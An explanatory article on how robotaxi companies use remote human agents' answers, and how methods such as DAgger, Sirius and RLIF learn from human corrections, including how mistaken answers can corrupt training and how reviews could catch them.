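In Waymo's remote assistance service, the car and the agent communicate mainly through questions and answers, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). If traffic cones are arranged oddly, for example, the software may prompt the agent to identify which lane they close. The agent sees live video and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recording. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and the software can use or reject their advice.

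Other companies gave US Senator Edward Markey similar assurances in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) argues that the Austin event casts doubt on such assurances.

The doubt is fair, although Waymo's assurance was also narrower than it sounds. Waymo told the senator that its software is designed to reject suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. But an obstacle check could approve a path past a stopped bus even though the law forbids taking it and a child may be about to step out. To prevent the violation, the software would have had to reject the agent's statement about the signals.

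The senator's report also raises the questions of whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The staff described in the report as lacking US licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, far less than the time the car had been standing there. A poor picture, a confusing screen or a hasty glance would each fit the published facts.

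### What happens to the answers

Waymo told the senator that it logs every exchange between an agent and a car and audits the exchanges regularly. It uses recorded events to train new agents, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained. Waymo declined to describe any crashes or near misses that remote advice had contributed to, saying the information was confidential. In its reply, Waymo did not mention training the driving software on agents' answers. Waymo (2023) had written in an earlier post that its software learns from road events across the whole fleet, but that statement leaves unclear whether the software also learns from remote answers.

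Motional, another robotaxi company, was more explicit in its reply, writing that path plans reviewed by a person "can become high-confidence training data" to reduce requests for help and share the lessons across the fleet. The share of its remote sessions that dealt with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the fall to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres, but does not say how much of this improvement came from training on reviewed plans. It reports no crash or near miss in which remote help played a part.

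### How a correction becomes a lesson

The standard method for learning from corrections is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and record the situations it gets into.
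3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The expert's answers cover situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out. In a racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while one trained only on a person's own driving did not improve with more data. If the policy can recover from a mistake with limited harm, doubling the length of the task only doubles the expected harm.

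That guarantee is relative to the expert. If the expert is consistently wrong about some situation, a policy that has learned perfectly will be wrong there too. Every round also reuses all the earlier answers, so a mistake from the first round is still in the data in the last round.

Later methods require less of the person. In Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), someone watches a working robot and takes over when it seems about to fail. Retraining gives extra weight to the person's actions and discards the robot's actions from just before the takeover, because they probably led to the trouble. Liu and colleagues report a 27% improvement in success rate over the best earlier methods on real robots.

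Both adjustments do harm if the person was wrong to step in. If takeovers make up 5% of the recorded steps but receive half the total weight, each takeover step counts 19 times as much as any other step. If a system like this had treated the Austin exchange as a takeover, it would have given extra weight to driving past the bus and dropped the car's correct decision to wait from the training data.

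An answer can also become the label for a picture. Suppose a network learns to judge whether a bus's signals are on from 10,000 clear pictures with correct labels and 20 pictures of buses against a low sun, labeled with remote agents' answers. The signals are on in all 20. If agents wrongly answered "No" for 12 of them, the network may learn that signals seen against a low sun are off. As with the box's odd lid, a few false labels can determine what the network learns about a rare case. This can happen without an adversary, because the software asks agents about views that are hard to interpret, and those views may be hard for people too.

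Such a lesson can also prevent its own correction. Once the network classifies the signals as off with high confidence, the software stops requesting help, so no agent can give the right answer. The number of requests falls, just as it would if the software had improved, and a company that measures progress by that number would count the drop as a success.

### Correctors who are clumsy, inconsistent or wrong

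Correcting a machine can be harder than operating it. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had people label the right movements for a robot that was separating objects on a table, and the labels could be highly inconsistent. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019), in *HG-DAgger*, suggest one reason: a person who gives corrections without being in control does not feel the machine respond as expected. Their method gives the person full control from when they step in until they hand it back, and it did better than DAgger in simulated and real driving tests. A remote agent who answers a robotaxi's question is also not in control, and may never find out whether the answer was right.

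Some methods are meant to let robots learn even from people who correct them poorly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises the robot whenever someone steps in, and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes stepping in unnecessary, so the robot doesn't have to copy the person's actions. Its advantage over methods like DAgger was greatest when the correctors were unskilled. *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats a correction as evidence about a range of better actions instead of as the one right action, which made learning more robust to noisy feedback.

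These methods work when a person notices the right problem but corrects it clumsily. The Austin answer was clear and precise, but the opposite of the truth. Penalising interventions would not help if people stepped in to hurry along a car that was right to wait. Allowing for a range of actions around the person's answer would not help either, because a range around "drive on" does not include "stay".

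It is still common to assume that the person is right. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a vision-language-action model that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. The training software estimates whether each of the robot's own actions helped, but it counts every human correction as good. This is reasonable when a skilled operator frees a stuck gripper, and the phone-packing fleet's large gains after corrections show that such help can be valuable. But the software would also count a mistaken correction as good.

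### Checking an answer before acting on it and before learning from it

A stopped car usually has time for a second agent to answer. Suppose each agent is wrong 1% of the time, whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No", and the car may pass a bus only if two agents both answer "No". If their mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing the car to pass falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Unnecessary waits rise from 1% to about 2%, because either agent can now cause one. The second answer helps less if both agents look at the same blurred picture, so the second agent should see another camera view or a longer stretch of video.

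The software can also weigh an answer against its own sensors. Suppose the cameras put the probability that the signals are on at 90%, and an agent who is right 99% of the time answers "No". If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the probability that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

That probability is far too high for driving past children. If the cameras had put it at 50%, the same answer would have reduced it to 1%. A reliable agent's answer can therefore be enough to settle a real doubt but not to overrule strong evidence. When the evidence is that strong, the car should keep waiting and ask again.

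Before anyone reuses an answer for training, a reviewer can check it with more time and more evidence than the agent had. If later video shows the bus folding in its stop arms, the arms must have been out earlier. The bus may also have its own cameras, as in Austin. May Mobility told Senator Markey that it records its agents' screens, which could help a reviewer tell whether an agent misread the picture or the picture itself was bad.

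Reviewing a random 5% of answers would miss about 95% of the mistakes. It would be better to use the same effort to review the answers that contradicted the software's own estimate or set a stopped car moving, and to keep those answers out of the training data until someone has confirmed them. Provenance records, like those for demonstrations, would also let the company recheck the earlier answers of an agent who loses certification.
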